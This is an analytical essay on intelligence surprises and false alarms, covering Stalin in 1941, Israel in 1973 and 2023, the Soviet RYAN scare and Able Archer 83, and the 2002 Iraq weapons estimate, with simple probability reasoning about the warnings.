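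Murphy blames Stalin far more directly. In the passages that HistoryNet quotes, he finds the cause in "Stalin's personality, his gross errors of judgment" and the ideological system he had built. Stalin accepted German deception and rejected valid intelligence from his own agents. Murphy also calls the Western warnings well-intentioned, which is less convincing. Churchill's information was accurate, but Britain was fighting Germany without a major ally and would have gained a great deal from Soviet entry into the war. Stalin recognized this motive but wrongly took it as proof that the warning was false.

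Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, and Rose McDermott, an American political scientist, also emphasize personality. In *Intelligence Success and Failure* (2017) they compare surprises with later cases in which warnings succeeded, often within the same war. They argue that the chief cause of failure is motivated bias, in which a central figure needs a certain answer to be true and so shuts out doubt. Wohlstetter, by contrast, described capable analysts innocently misreading a confusing mass of evidence. Stalin badly needed peace in 1941 and saw conspiracies almost everywhere, but he suspected the people who brought warnings and hardly ever doubted the reassurances.

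Stalin's generals saw much of the same evidence, so comparing him with them helps to separate these explanations. Zhukov and Timoshenko wrote in a plan of May 15 that Germany had fully mobilized its army and could strike before the Red Army deployed. On June 21 they wanted the troops in their positions. If they reached better conclusions from similar information, the information cannot have been the whole problem, which favors Murphy's explanation and that of Bar-Joseph and McDermott. Zhukov's memoirs are weak support for this, since Hill suspects that he exaggerated how often he contradicted Stalin, but the May plan is a document from the time. Stalin may also have given more weight to the risk of provocation because he, unlike the generals, had to manage relations with Germany.

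Stalin's personality does not easily explain why he did better a few months later. In the autumn of 1941 he used intelligence that Japan would not attack the Soviet Union to help justify moving troops from the Far East to defend Moscow. Bar-Joseph and McDermott count the battle for Moscow as a success and attribute the change to learning from the earlier disaster. That is plausible, but this report was also easier to believe because he badly wanted it to be true, and it allowed him to do what he needed to do anyway.

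### How much of the caution was reasonable

The BBC's *Barbarossa Hitler Stalin* reports the view of Arsen Martirosyan, a former Soviet intelligence officer known for defending Stalin's war record, that Stalin lacked reliable evidence and had good reason to fear German misinformation. Stalin did have good reason to fear misinformation, and the predicted invasion dates and the spies' reports were unreliable, but the estimate of 103 to 107 German divisions was reliable evidence.

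Stalin was right that Germany would be foolish to fight on two fronts, and Hill agrees. Germany was also already getting Soviet raw materials through trade. These were good reasons not to attack, but Stalin wrongly assumed that Hitler would judge the risk as he did. Hitler told Finland's Marshal Mannerheim in 1942 that he had had no idea how many tanks the Soviet Union possessed.

Stalin's fear of provoking Germany was more reasonable than it seems in hindsight. In 1914, Germany had declared war on Russia after Russia ordered general mobilization. According to Molotov, Stalin believed that the Soviet Union could not fight Germany on equal terms before 1943. The Soviet mobilization plan assigned 6.5 million men to the west, but only 2.9 million were there on June 22. Molotov insisted in old age that the war could have started much earlier if the government had trusted the reports and gone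 onto a war footing.

His argument depends on whether Hitler had already decided. If he had, an alert could at most bring the attack forward by some weeks, and the Germans would then meet troops who were ready. If he had not, an alert might cause a war that would otherwise come later or not at all. Let *p* be the probability that Hitler had decided, *B* the losses that an alert would then prevent, *q* the chance that an alert would provoke an undecided Hitler, and *C* the cost of a war begun that way. An alert was worth ordering if

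*pB* > (1 − *p*)*qC*.

Suppose an alert had a one in four chance of provoking an undecided Hitler, and a provoked war would do twice as much harm as the alert could prevent. Stalin should then have ordered the alert once he thought the chance that Hitler had already decided to attack was above one in three. Nobody can know his real estimates, but his agents had reported a firm decision in April, and the buildup had grown since. To keep waiting in June, he had to be either confident that the agents were wrong or extremely afraid of provoking Hitler.

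The risk of provoking Germany also depended on the kind of alert, but Stalin treated small and large responses as if they carried nearly the same risk. Full mobilization would have been impossible to hide, though he did quietly move some divisions west and call up reservists under the pretext of exercises. Yet Hill notes that the fear of provocation even kept front-line units from setting up basic anti-tank defenses, which the Germans would hardly have mistaken for preparations to invade. Other concessions actively helped Germany. Jesse Greenspan, writing for History.com, describes an order not to fire on German aircraft, which let them photograph Soviet territory freely. At the end of May, according to Zhukov, Stalin let German teams search the border region for the graves of soldiers from the First World War.

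Stalin was more prudent about the boldest response. Zhukov and Timoshenko's plan of May 15 proposed a pre-emptive strike on the German armies gathering in Poland, and Zhukov supposedly said after the war that Stalin had sharply rejected the idea before seeing the plan. "Viktor Suvorov", the pseudonym of a former Soviet staff officer, later claimed that Hitler's attack had narrowly forestalled a Soviet invasion, but Steury writes that few historians think the Red Army was prepared for one. Many of its units lacked men, equipment and supplies. Hill finds it debatable whether the border armies would have achieved more by striking first than they did in June. He cites the Soviet offensive near Kharkov in May 1942, a failed pre-emptive attack that arguably helped the German offensive it was meant to forestall. He thinks far more Soviet troops could probably have helped wear the Germans down if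 the army had been deployed defensively, with even part of it properly ready.

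## The Yom Kippur War, 1973: a costly alert, then a late mobilization

Egypt and Syria attacked Israel at about two in the afternoon on October 6, 1973. It was Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year, and most Israelis were at home or in synagogue. The attackers wanted to recover land that Israel had captured in 1967. Egypt sought the Sinai Peninsula, where Israeli troops held a line along the Suez Canal, and Syria sought the Golan Heights, above northern Israel. Israel had the upper hand when the fighting stopped on October 25, but it had lost more than 2,500 soldiers. Unlike Stalin, Israel's leaders had already responded to one warning that year, preparing in the spring for a war that did not come. In October they waited until the morning of the attack to call up their reserves.

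Waiting was dangerous because Israel kept a small regular army and relied on reservists, whom it would mobilize when intelligence warned of war. Barnea traces this arrangement to David Ben-Gurion, Israel's first prime minister, who wanted to spend the country's money on development. According to Copple, the army expected 48 hours' notice of an Egyptian attack.

### The Concept

The Israeli government got its estimates of the risk of war from military intelligence, which assumed that Egypt would not go to war until it had aircraft or missiles that could strike deep inside Israel, and that Syria would not go to war without Egypt. Israelis later called these two assumptions "the Concept". General Eli Zeira, who became head of military intelligence in October 1972, held to them until the day of the attack.

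The Concept began as a reasonable account of Egyptian policy. Israeli planes had destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, and Egyptian leaders wanted long-range weapons from the Soviet Union before they fought again. Egyptian doctrine also called for opening a war with air strikes, so Zeira watched the airfields and, Copple writes, thought Egypt's air force could do nothing before the winter. But by late 1972 Anwar Sadat, the Egyptian president, had settled for a smaller war that did not require long-range bombers. His army would cross the canal under the cover of anti-aircraft missiles and seize a strip about 10 kilometers wide to break the diplomatic deadlock.

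Israeli analysts were sure that Egypt could not attack, so they had to find another explanation for every sign that it might. Egypt had held exercises near the canal every year since the late 1960s, and they took the troops there for another exercise. Israeli pilots had shot down 12 Syrian aircraft on September 13, 1973, so analysts thought Syria was building up its forces because it feared an Israeli attack. This explanation depended on the first, because they did not expect Syria to fight without Egypt, and so their mistake about Egypt misled Israel on both borders. The arrival of more troops and guns did little to correct the mistake, since a larger exercise would also have brought them.

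The estimate suited the government. According to Shalom (2024), Israel was content with the status quo and saw no benefit even in winning a war, because the great powers might then intervene. Early in 1973 Yitzhak Rabin, the outgoing ambassador in Washington, told Henry Kissinger, President Nixon's national security adviser, that everything in the Middle East was fine. Israelis also believed that the Arab armies feared theirs. According to The Algemeiner's *Golda Meir* (2020), an admiring opinion piece, Prime Minister Golda Meir asked in cabinet why the Arabs should be afraid, and intelligence officials replied that "the Arabs are always apprehensive".

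Meir had doubted such estimates before. Israel State Archives' *December 1972* describes meetings she called after Mossad sources reported that Sadat had ordered his army to open fire at the end of December. Zeira put the chance of a canal crossing "close to zero". David Elazar, the army's chief of staff, accepted this but still wanted to prepare, because Sadat "can do illogical and stupid things". Several ministers warned against relying too much on logic. Meir said of a war, "It isn't logical, it shouldn't happen, but it might." News then came that Sadat had given up the plan for the moment, so Zeira's estimate for December proved right.

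### The spring alert

New reports in the spring of 1973 pointed to an attack in mid-May. One came from Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's late president Nasser and a close adviser to Sadat, who spied for the Mossad. In April, Libyan Mirage and Iraqi Hunter aircraft arrived in Egypt. *The Collapse of the Israeli Intelligence's Conception* argues that these planes met the Concept's condition for war, so Israel could no longer dismiss the possibility of an attack. The government shared its analysis with the White House and the CIA, and the army revised its plans down to division level.

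Elazar and Moshe Dayan, the defense minister, began preparing for war under an alert called Blue-White. Zeira objected that war was still unlikely, but others outside Israel were more worried. The Jerusalem Post's *Golda's meltdown* mentions a May memo in which Roger Merrick, a fairly junior analyst at the US State Department, put the chance of an Egyptian–Israeli war within six months at better than even, unless there was a credible American peace initiative.

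The alert lasted until August 12. Published figures for its cost range from about $10 million to about $35 million, partly because authors count different measures. The army did not call up all its reserves, but it formed new units sooner than planned and moved the base of a reserve armored brigade closer to the Golan. According to Gat, that move and the tanks Elazar sent north in the autumn saved the Golan Heights. On that evidence, some of the money bought a lasting improvement in Israel's defenses, whether or not Sadat had meant to attack in May.

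Most Israeli leaders remembered that no war had come. Zeira had predicted this, disagreeing with Elazar, the chief of staff, and Dayan, the defense minister. Zeira's confidence and reputation grew. Elazar and Dayan had backed a costly alert that seemed unnecessary, and in the autumn they would have to decide whether to back another.

The alarm may not have been false. Egyptian planners had identified several periods in 1973 when the canal's currents and tides would suit a crossing, the earliest in May. Some historians believe that Sadat meant to attack then and postponed, partly because Syria was not ready. Sadat wrote in his memoirs that he had only wanted to make Israel mobilize for nothing. He had reason to present a postponement as a clever trick, so his account does not settle the matter, but no one has proved that he had firmly chosen a date.

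A quiet summer should have moved opinion toward Zeira, but only somewhat. Suppose a minister in April thought it equally likely that Sadat was bluffing and that he had a real plan. A bluff was certain to end without a war. A real plan would also end without a war if Sadat postponed it, and suppose the chance of that was one in two. The probability that he had been bluffing, after a summer without war, is then

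0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 2/3.

That leaves a one in three chance that Egypt had a plan and had postponed it, which would make an autumn attack more likely. A minister who overlooked the possibility of postponement would conclude that the spring reports had been worthless.

The government had directed the army to prepare for war at the end of the summer. The army ended the alert in August, weeks before that date, and the Soviet Union sent Egypt Scud missiles around the same time. By its own assumptions, the Concept was less reassuring in September than it had been in April.

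### From September 25 to October 5

King Hussein of Jordan was officially at war with Israel but had met its leaders in secret for years. Brookings' *Enigma* describes how he flew to a guesthouse in Israel on the evening of September 25 with his prime minister and intelligence chief. At meetings in May and August he had warned that the status quo could not last, but he had not sounded an alarm. This time he told Meir that the Syrian army was in position to attack. She asked whether Syria would fight without Egypt, and he said he thought the two would cooperate. According to the Pentagon's OSD Historical Office, Dayan and Zeira reassured her that Syria would not risk war without Egypt and that Egypt was ill-prepared.

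Hussein had in fact told her that Egypt would be involved. Her advisers answered with the estimate he was contradicting.

The army did take precautions on the Golan. Elazar later said, in JTA's *Elazar Defends Army's Conduct of War*, that troops first went on alert ten days before the war, which would be September 26. By October 6 he had raised the number of tanks on the Golan from 77 to 177. The army paid less attention to the Sinai, where it believed it had more room to retreat.

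Egypt meanwhile announced that it was calling up four divisions of reservists for its exercise, which began on October 1. That day and on October 3, Benjamin Siman-Tov, a lieutenant in the intelligence section of Israel's Southern Command, wrote that the exercise was probably a cover for a real attack. His superior did not pass the papers on. Zeira's deputy told Meir on October 3 that war remained unlikely. On October 4 Egypt said it was releasing 20,000 reservists, which made the exercise look even more like the earlier ones. Copple points out that Egypt only needed to make Israel hesitate for the two days that mobilization took, and did not need to hide its preparations completely.

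On the same night, Soviet families began to leave Egypt and Syria in a hurry. An exercise did not explain this, and Zeira had no good explanation either. He admitted that he did not know why 11 Soviet transport planes had landed in the two countries, according to General Staff minutes described by Israel National News. He still told the General Staff on October 5 that the chance of imminent war was "lower than low", according to records quoted in The Times of Israel's *Also released, scathing exchange general had with war probe*.

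Zeira's agency sent out a review that day that listed many warning signs but concluded that war was improbable. Five of its six senior analysts of Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely, but the review's readers did not learn this. Elazar put the regular army on its highest alert but, as *From Low Probability to Yom Kippur War* (2014) records, did not call up the reserves. At 4:45 that afternoon military intelligence received an intercepted message explaining that the evacuation was happening because the Soviet Union expected its allies to attack. Military intelligence kept this message, which the Times of Israel account calls "golden", from the government for more than ten hours.

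Israeli engineers had also planted listening devices on Egyptian communication lines, for use when war might be near. Zeira left them off for most of the crisis, apparently because he feared the Egyptians would find them. Bar-Joseph argues that Elazar and Dayan believed the devices were on, and so took the absence of alarming intercepts as evidence that Egypt was not preparing for war. Zeira disputed the accusation. If Bar-Joseph is right, the leaders were worse off than if the devices had not existed, because they drew reassurance from devices that were switched off.

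Late that evening in London, Marwan told Zvi Zamir, the head of the Mossad, that Egypt and Syria would attack the next day. He put the probability at 99 percent, leaving one percent in case Sadat changed his mind. Zamir's message reached Meir's military secretary, who woke her at 3:50 a.m. According to the secretary's account, preserved in the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, she replied, "I knew that this would happen". Marwan had said the attack would come in the early evening, about four hours later than it did. Zeira later accused him of being a double agent, and the wrong hour is part of the case against him, though a traitor who wanted Egypt to succeed would hardly have given Israel ten hours' notice.

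### The morning of October 6

Meir met Elazar, Dayan, Zeira and two other ministers at 8:05. Elazar wanted to call up 200,000 reservists and bomb Syria before it attacked. Dayan proposed calling up only 50,000 to 60,000 and adding more during the night if necessary. Ynet's *Morning of Yom Kippur War* quotes his fear that if Israel mobilized everyone before a shot was fired, the world would immediately call it the aggressor. Elazar replied that calling up 70,000 would cause much the same outcry as calling up 200,000. If he was right, Dayan's compromise would have caused most of the same diplomatic damage with much less military benefit.

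Zeira still doubted there would be a war. He said the Arab armies were prepared but knew they would lose, and that Sadat had no need to fight. Meir sided with Elazar on the reserves. She said that if war came, Israel had to be in the best possible position.

Meir postponed a decision on the air strike, in effect refusing it. Elazar said that his pilots could destroy the Syrian air force by noon and save many lives, but would need another 30 hours to deal with the anti-aircraft missiles. Dayan would not allow a strike even five minutes before the Arabs fired. Meir told her colleagues that it was tempting but that "this is not 1967". Israel had struck first from narrow borders in 1967, and many foreign governments had understood, but by 1973 it held wide territories far from its cities.

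Her main reason was that Israel would need American weapons and diplomatic support. Kissinger, by then also secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors never to let Israel be seen to start a war. Tsoref adds in *Golda Meir's Leadership in the Yom Kippur War* that Meir had been foreign minister after the 1956 Sinai campaign, which Israel began without American consent and ended with a reluctant withdrawal. At 10:15 she promised the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, that Israel would not strike first. Kissinger passed the promise to the Soviets and the Egyptians, then told an Israeli diplomat that Israel was now committed to it.

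Marwan had suggested a smaller step than a strike or a full mobilization, which was to publish a news item showing Egypt that Israel knew its plan. Ynet (2018) describes a letter in which Zamir relayed the idea. Keating's report served a similar purpose, since Meir had asked that Egypt and Syria be told that Israel knew what was coming. They attacked anyway, but this was a poor test of Marwan's idea because fewer than four hours remained, both armies were in position, and the same message assured them that Israel would not strike first.

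The Syrian guns opened fire while the cabinet was still meeting. Reports and consultation had taken up nearly half the remaining time, and reservists heard their call-up codes on the radio after the war had begun. Gat notes that Israeli tanks in the Sinai had also not moved to their forward positions in time, because commanders feared that Egypt would mistake the move for the start of an Israeli attack. Stalin had held back his border troops for a similar reason.

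Meir regretted her decision the next day, when Syrian units were close to the Jordan River. If Israel faced such a situation again, she said, "we have to ignore the world and let the army start". Tsoref finds no other moment of such regret in the war. At first, her restraint brought less than she had hoped, because the United States sent no major arms shipments in the first week. Kissinger helped Israel delay a ceasefire until its army had recovered, and the weapons came afterwards. Nobody can say whether they would have come if Israel had struck first. The benefit of a strike is also uncertain, because the estimate came from the general arguing for it, and Israel lost many aircraft to Arab missiles in the first days.

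The refusal is therefore hard to count as a mistake. The failure to mobilize on October 5 is easier to judge. Mobilizing would not have required an attack, and Elazar said that calling up the reserves 24 or 48 hours earlier would have changed the war and reduced casualties. Harkabi, in *Interlude Complacent Alert*, attributes the delay partly to fear that total mobilization would escalate the crisis, and partly to a continuing belief that Egypt was only conducting an exercise. But Egypt's army was already at the canal, and Sadat had already chosen the date of the attack.

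### The commission and its reforms

Ministers were asking why the reserves had come so late before the war was two days old. Israel State Archives' *Golda Meir's Government and the Agranat Report, April 1974* reports the question from a night meeting on October 7. In November the government appointed a commission under Shimon Agranat, the president of the Supreme Court. Its interim report of April 1974 blamed the intelligence failure on three things:

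- Zeira and his senior staff held stubbornly to the Concept, without testing it against new information.
- Zeira had assured the army that he could give enough warning to mobilize, although he had no sound basis for the promise.
- His analysts had many warning signs in the last days and explained them away as an exercise in Egypt and defensive measures in Syria.

The commission recommended removing Zeira and three other intelligence officers. It recommended removing Elazar too, because he had accepted the estimate too readily and had not mobilized in time. It found that Meir had acted properly and did not hold Dayan personally responsible. Many Israelis thought this unfair to Elazar, who had argued for stronger action on October 6 than Dayan had. Meir resigned within days of the report. The commission had some grounds for treating the two men differently, since Dayan was a minister who relied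 on his professional advisers. Yet Dayan too had accepted the assessment that there was no danger of war, despite warnings from several sources (Center for Israel Education, 2014).

Zeira argued in his defense that the government had received a warning that was "very serious" but "not final and absolute", as The Jerusalem Post's *Reopened Yom Kippur War archive reveals new docs from Arganot Commission* quotes him. That is true, and it would be true of almost every warning. But Israel's mobilization system required a decision two days ahead, when no warning was likely to be final, and Zeira's own estimates had made the evidence seem weaker than it was.

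Later writers have also examined decisions made outside Zeira's agency. INSS's *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, by Shmuel Even, praises Elazar for raising the regular army's alert despite the intelligence estimate, but finds that he and Dayan did not properly assess the risk that the regular army would fail to hold until the reserves arrived. Doran, in *The Hidden Calculation Behind the Yom Kippur War*, goes further and argues that Israel might have acted much the same even if it had been certain of the attack, because its leaders would still have underestimated the attackers and were bound by choices made three years earlier. Meir's decisions on the morning of October 6 partly support him. She was convinced by then that war was coming and still refused to strike first, but she called up the reserves as soon as she believed the warning.

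The commission mostly recommended changes to who assessed the evidence. It wanted more than one agency to estimate the risk of war, and more room for officers to disagree. The Mossad and the Foreign Ministry built up their own research staffs. Military intelligence set up a small review department, often called the devil's advocate unit, whose officers argue against the prevailing estimate and can send their papers directly to senior leaders.

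Barnea thinks the most important recommendation was to appoint an independent intelligence adviser to the prime minister. A committee had already proposed one in 1963. The government appointed Yehoshafat Harkabi, a former head of military intelligence, who resigned after a year because he lacked resources and the agencies did not cooperate with him. Barnea writes that no one has held the post since. In 2004, a parliamentary committee recommended that the prime minister's office have its own intelligence unit, but the government did not create one.

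### October 7, 2023

Hamas, the Palestinian group that governed Gaza, broke through the Israeli border fence on October 7, 2023, fifty years and a day after the 1973 surprise attack. Its fighters killed about 1,200 people and took about 250 hostages. Israeli intelligence had obtained a Hamas plan, which Israelis called "Jericho Wall", for such an assault. Copple recounts that, 14 months before the attack, officers in the army's signals intelligence unit had dismissed the plan as "aspirational" and "totally imaginative".

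The Israeli army published the main findings of its inquiries in February 2025, describing a belief that Hamas did not want a large war and that Israel would have notice if this changed. Days later the Shin Bet, the domestic security service, published its own findings, which also blamed a policy of buying quiet in Gaza that had let Hamas grow stronger. In November 2025 a panel of senior reserve officers under General Sami Turgeman reviewed the army's inquiries and found that intelligence had exceptionally good information but still gave no warning. All these findings came from the agencies themselves or from former colleagues, so they may be too gentle on particular people. The admissions that the information was available are more credible.

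Much as in 1973, earlier activity that had proved harmless made real preparations look routine. Hamas had trained openly, even on television, for a large raid across the border, and Gat writes that military intelligence took this as an effort to keep the fighters ready and motivated. The night before the attack, officers saw that Hamas members had switched on Israeli SIM cards in their phones, but did not think this decisive because Hamas had done it before without attacking.

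In 1973 a second opinion could have made a difference, because the Mossad had Marwan as a source and its head had questioned Zeira's estimate. By 2023 the army, the Shin Bet and the political leadership all believed that Hamas was deterred. Having more agencies did not help much, because a second agency that agrees for the same reason adds little evidence.

The devil's advocate unit also existed. Colleagues know that its officers have a duty to disagree, so a dissenting paper from the unit is less informative than the same paper from an analyst who has changed his mind. Siman-Tov had no such duty in 1973, so his dissent was more informative, but it never got past his superior. A formal channel can get a dissent like his heard, but it cannot oblige a general to move troops, and over the years the unit builds up a record of false alarms, like Zeira's red parrot.

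Israel had better fallback defenses in 1973 than in 2023. In early October 1973, Elazar did not think war was likely, but he sent tanks to the Golan in case the estimate was wrong, because a Syrian attack there would threaten nearby civilians. In 2023, Gat writes, officers had misjudged Hamas's capabilities as well as its intentions, and the troops on the Gaza border were not even on the standard dawn alert.

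## Two false alarms: the Soviet search for a first strike, 1981–84, and Iraq's weapons, 2002–03

Governments also see dangers that do not exist. In the early 1980s Soviet leaders ordered their spies to look for preparations for a surprise nuclear attack, which the United States and its NATO allies were not planning. In 2002 American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators later found that it had no stockpile of either. The Soviet alarm passed without a war, but the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003.

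### The indicators of Operation RYAN

In May 1981 Yuri Andropov, head of the KGB, the Soviet security and intelligence service, told its officers that their main objective was "not to miss the military preparations of the enemy". Andropov had no evidence that NATO meant to attack, according to the National Security Archive (2018), a Washington research group. The search became Operation RYAN, after the Russian initials for "nuclear missile attack".

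*A Cold War Conundrum*, a CIA study, attributes RYAN partly to Soviet leaders' memories of the German invasion of 1941. The historian Simon Miles notes in *The War Scare That Wasn't* that the top Soviet commanders of the 1980s had come of age during that war. Soviet leaders also expected to have very little time to respond to an attack. The United States was due to place Pershing II missiles in West Germany at the end of 1983, and Andropov believed these could reach Soviet territory in about six minutes, compared with thirty for missiles launched from America.

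A government that has six minutes to respond after a missile launch needs evidence from the days before it. In February 1983 the KGB told its station chiefs abroad that RYAN should lengthen this "period of anticipation" and sent them a list of indicators to watch. Miles describes the indicators under four headings, and E-International Relations mentions others that the KGB sent to London. The last column of the table below gives, for each indicator, an ordinary explanation that a station could not easily have ruled out.

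| Heading | Signs of a coming attack | Ordinary explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Political and military | Officials leaving receptions abruptly; lit windows and full parking lots at ministries; more maintenance of nuclear missiles | A budget dispute; routine upkeep |
| Intelligence | Tighter travel rules for Soviet-bloc diplomats | A spy scandal |
| Civil defense | Blood drives; checks on fallout shelters; museums closing to move their artifacts | A donation campaign; a renovation |
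| Economic | Large transfers to banks in neutral countries; mass slaughter of livestock | Nervous investors; an animal disease |

Some indicators made no sense where the KGB applied them. Its stations had to report the price of blood, although British donors were unpaid, and to question clergymen, who had no special knowledge of nuclear plans. The National Security Archive judges many of the indicators very poor but thinks that watching missile depots and communications lines might have revealed a real attack.

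The number of indicators was itself a problem. The final list, which the Soviet bloc's intelligence services agreed on only in 1986, had 292. If each had a one in twenty chance of appearing in an ordinary fortnight, stations would report about 15 every fortnight, and analysts who didn't know this would mistake 15 for a sign of crisis. A list of indicators for a rival's AI project would need a similar baseline for ordinary periods, since laboratory staff also work late before routine product releases.

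### Reports that the officers did not believe

Stations had to report on RYAN every two weeks, even if they had learned nothing. *The Soviet "War Scare"*, a secret review for the White House by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board (1990), reports that none of the London officers who worked on RYAN thought an attack was near. Two of them told their chief that Moscow was mistaken. They suspected that the London station was partly to blame, because it had been sending alarmist reports to satisfy headquarters.

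Much of what the West knew about RYAN came from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for the British. In a remark reproduced by the Nuclear Museum, he said the London operation at times "more closely resembled the Marx Brothers than Dr. Strangelove". He also wrote that stations had to pass on alarming information even when they doubted it.

An officer could accurately report that a ministry's windows were lit and still mislead Moscow, because he left out his own opinion that it meant nothing. Headquarters collected these worrying facts and asked for more. Soviet leaders were getting their own belief that an attack might come back as evidence, much as Golikov's summaries in 1941 had reinforced Stalin's belief that an attack was unlikely. The Wilson Center's *Forecasting Nuclear War* adds that the reporting continued into 1989, long after relations with Washington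 had improved.

The KGB also had a computer model that scored Soviet strength against American strength, which was fixed at 100. According to the board, the model weighed 40,000 items, and its designers thought the Soviet Union safe at 60 and in serious danger below 40. By 1984 the score had fallen to 45. The model could at best measure whether the United States was able to attack, and the KGB assumed that a much stronger United States might want to.

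Miles doubts that any of this mattered much. He portrays RYAN in 1983 as an unfinished research project whose scientists were still arguing about which indicators to use. A month before the NATO exercise that supposedly set off the crisis, Vladimir Kryuchkov, the KGB's head of foreign intelligence, told East German colleagues that the central decisions about RYAN had yet to be made. Markus Wolf, the East German spy chief, thought RYAN a "burdensome waste of time". The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because the KGB was already collecting reports in 1983 but had not agreed on how to weigh them.

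### Able Archer 83

Soviet forces had already acted on one false alarm that year, with deadly results. American naval aircraft had probably flown over Soviet-held islands in the Pacific that spring, and Andropov, by then the Soviet leader, had ordered his forces to shoot down any further intruders. On September 1 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, killing all 269 people aboard. Kryuchkov said privately that the Soviets would not have fired on a plane they knew to be carrying passengers, but that "everything pointed in the other direction". Later that month Soviet satellites gave a false warning of incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, dismissed the alarm, and the General Staff accepted his judgment.

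Able Archer was NATO's yearly rehearsal of the procedures for releasing nuclear weapons. It ran from November 7 to 11, 1983, mostly in command posts, and its scenario was a Soviet invasion of Western Europe that escalated to nuclear war. That year the headquarters practiced new release procedures and simulated each stage of rising alert. *The 1983 War Scare Declassified and For Real* (Jones, Blanton and Harper, 2015) adds that some American aircraft taxied out with realistic dummy warheads, and that 19,000 troops had flown to Europe under radio silence for the larger series of exercises. The White House tried to avoid a misunderstanding by keeping President Reagan and other senior officials out of Able Archer.

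Soviet planners had reason to be suspicious of exercises, because the Soviet Union had used one as cover for its invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 and Egypt had done the same for its attack in 1973. During Able Archer, Soviet and allied forces flew more than 36 intelligence missions and suspended other flights from November 4 to 10. Soviet helicopters carried nuclear weapons to the units that would use them. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, the intelligence chief of the US Air Force in Europe, saw the Soviet alert and chose not to match it. The Soviet forces stood down after the exercise ended.

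### How close it came to war

American analysts concluded in May 1984 that Soviet leaders did not perceive a genuine danger of war and that their talk of war was propaganda. Perroots never accepted this, and the letter he wrote on retiring led the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board to review the evidence. The board concluded that some Soviet leaders had really feared a first strike, and that the United States might have unknowingly put its relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger". It acknowledged that it was hard to tell how deep the fear went, and that American intelligence had detected no large-scale mobilization.

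Miles argues that the leaders in Moscow were never seriously afraid of Able Archer, and several kinds of evidence support him:

- The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, discussed only domestic business at its first meeting after the exercise.
- East Germany had a spy inside NATO, Rainer Rupp, who reported no sign of preparations for war.
- Soviet listeners were monitoring the channels that would carry a real order to release nuclear weapons, and thought they would recognize one.
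- The Soviet alert ended on November 9, just as the simulated war turned nuclear. A leader who feared a disguised attack would hardly have relaxed then.

The last point is less certain than the others, because the board said only that the alert had ended by November 11. Miles also observes that the main published accounts of a near-war are four versions of Gordievsky's recollections. Later authors cited these versions and then one another, so claims from one witness appeared to come from many.

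The National Security Archive replies that Soviet defense minister Dmitry Ustinov complained in the newspaper *Pravda* that NATO exercises had become hard to distinguish from a real deployment for attack. Ustinov may have meant it, but he was also taking part in a public campaign against the Pershing missiles. The Archive itself finds no evidence that a Soviet launch was imminent. An *Editorial Note* on the records also leaves the cause of the Soviet response unclear.

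Miles is more convincing about the risk of war, because American records of Soviet aircraft movements cannot show what the Politburo thought. But the board was right that the analysts of 1984 had been far too sure. It proposed that analysts write out each plausible explanation and estimate both how likely it was and how much harm would follow if the United States wrongly rejected it. In this case the explanations were propaganda, a power struggle in Moscow and real fear. Analysts could have judged real fear the least likely of the three and still told commanders to be careful, because dismissing it wrongly might have meant nuclear war. Perroots was careful, but the board noted that he acted on instinct and without guidance.

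### The estimate on Iraq

Saddam Hussein's Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and UN inspectors had left the country in December 1998. In September 2002, as the Bush administration pressed for military action, members of the Senate intelligence committee asked for a National Intelligence Estimate, the joint judgment of the American intelligence agencies. According to *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*, a chapter of the committee's later inquiry, the agencies had never before devoted an estimate to Iraq's weapons. They finished this one by October 1.

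In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), US intelligence agencies had high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was expanding its programs. They had moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to build one between 2007 and 2009. They estimated the chemical stockpile at 100 to 500 metric tons, while admitting in the same sentence that they had "little specific information" about it. They also had high confidence that they were not detecting parts of the programs.

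The nuclear judgment depended heavily on Iraq's attempts to buy high-strength aluminum tubes in large numbers. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The Energy Department, which had the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else but still agreed that Iraq was reviving its nuclear program. The State Department's intelligence bureau disagreed with the majority on both points. It thought the tubes were far more likely to be for artillery rockets, partly because Iraq was making so little effort to hide the purchases.

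Three days later the CIA published an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002). The classified text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programs. The public version left out "We judge that", so it presented an inference as a fact. It mentioned that some specialists thought the tubes were for conventional weapons, but didn't name the departments that held this view.

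### What the investigators found

After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group searched the country for more than a year. Its final report, which Charles Duelfer delivered in September 2004, concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear program in 1991, and had given up its biological program by the mid-1990s. Searchers found only scattered old chemical shells, and the tubes were for rockets. The estimate had been right that Iraq's missiles exceeded the permitted range. Duelfer also concluded that Saddam hoped to rebuild his weapons once sanctions ended, and had not wanted Iran to know how weak he was.

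President Bush appointed a commission under Laurence Silberman, a federal judge, and Charles Robb, a former senator, to explain the failure. The commission reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their judgments about Iraq's weapons.

The commission found that the biological judgment rested almost entirely on an Iraqi engineer in Germany, code-named Curveball, who had made his story up. He claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories that made germ weapons, and German intelligence passed on about a hundred reports from him without letting American officers question him properly. In February 2003 Colin Powell, the secretary of state, told the UN Security Council that four sources had described the laboratories. Curveball was one of the four, and American military intelligence had labeled another a fabricator in May 2002, but the agencies went on using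 that source's report.

Suppose an eyewitness report is three times as likely if the laboratories exist as if they do not, and an analyst begins with even odds. Four independent witnesses would raise the odds to 81 to 1 (3 × 3 × 3 × 3), or about 99 percent. One witness whose story appears in four reports would raise them only to 3 to 1, or 75 percent. An analyst who could not find out who the witnesses were could not tell which figure applied.

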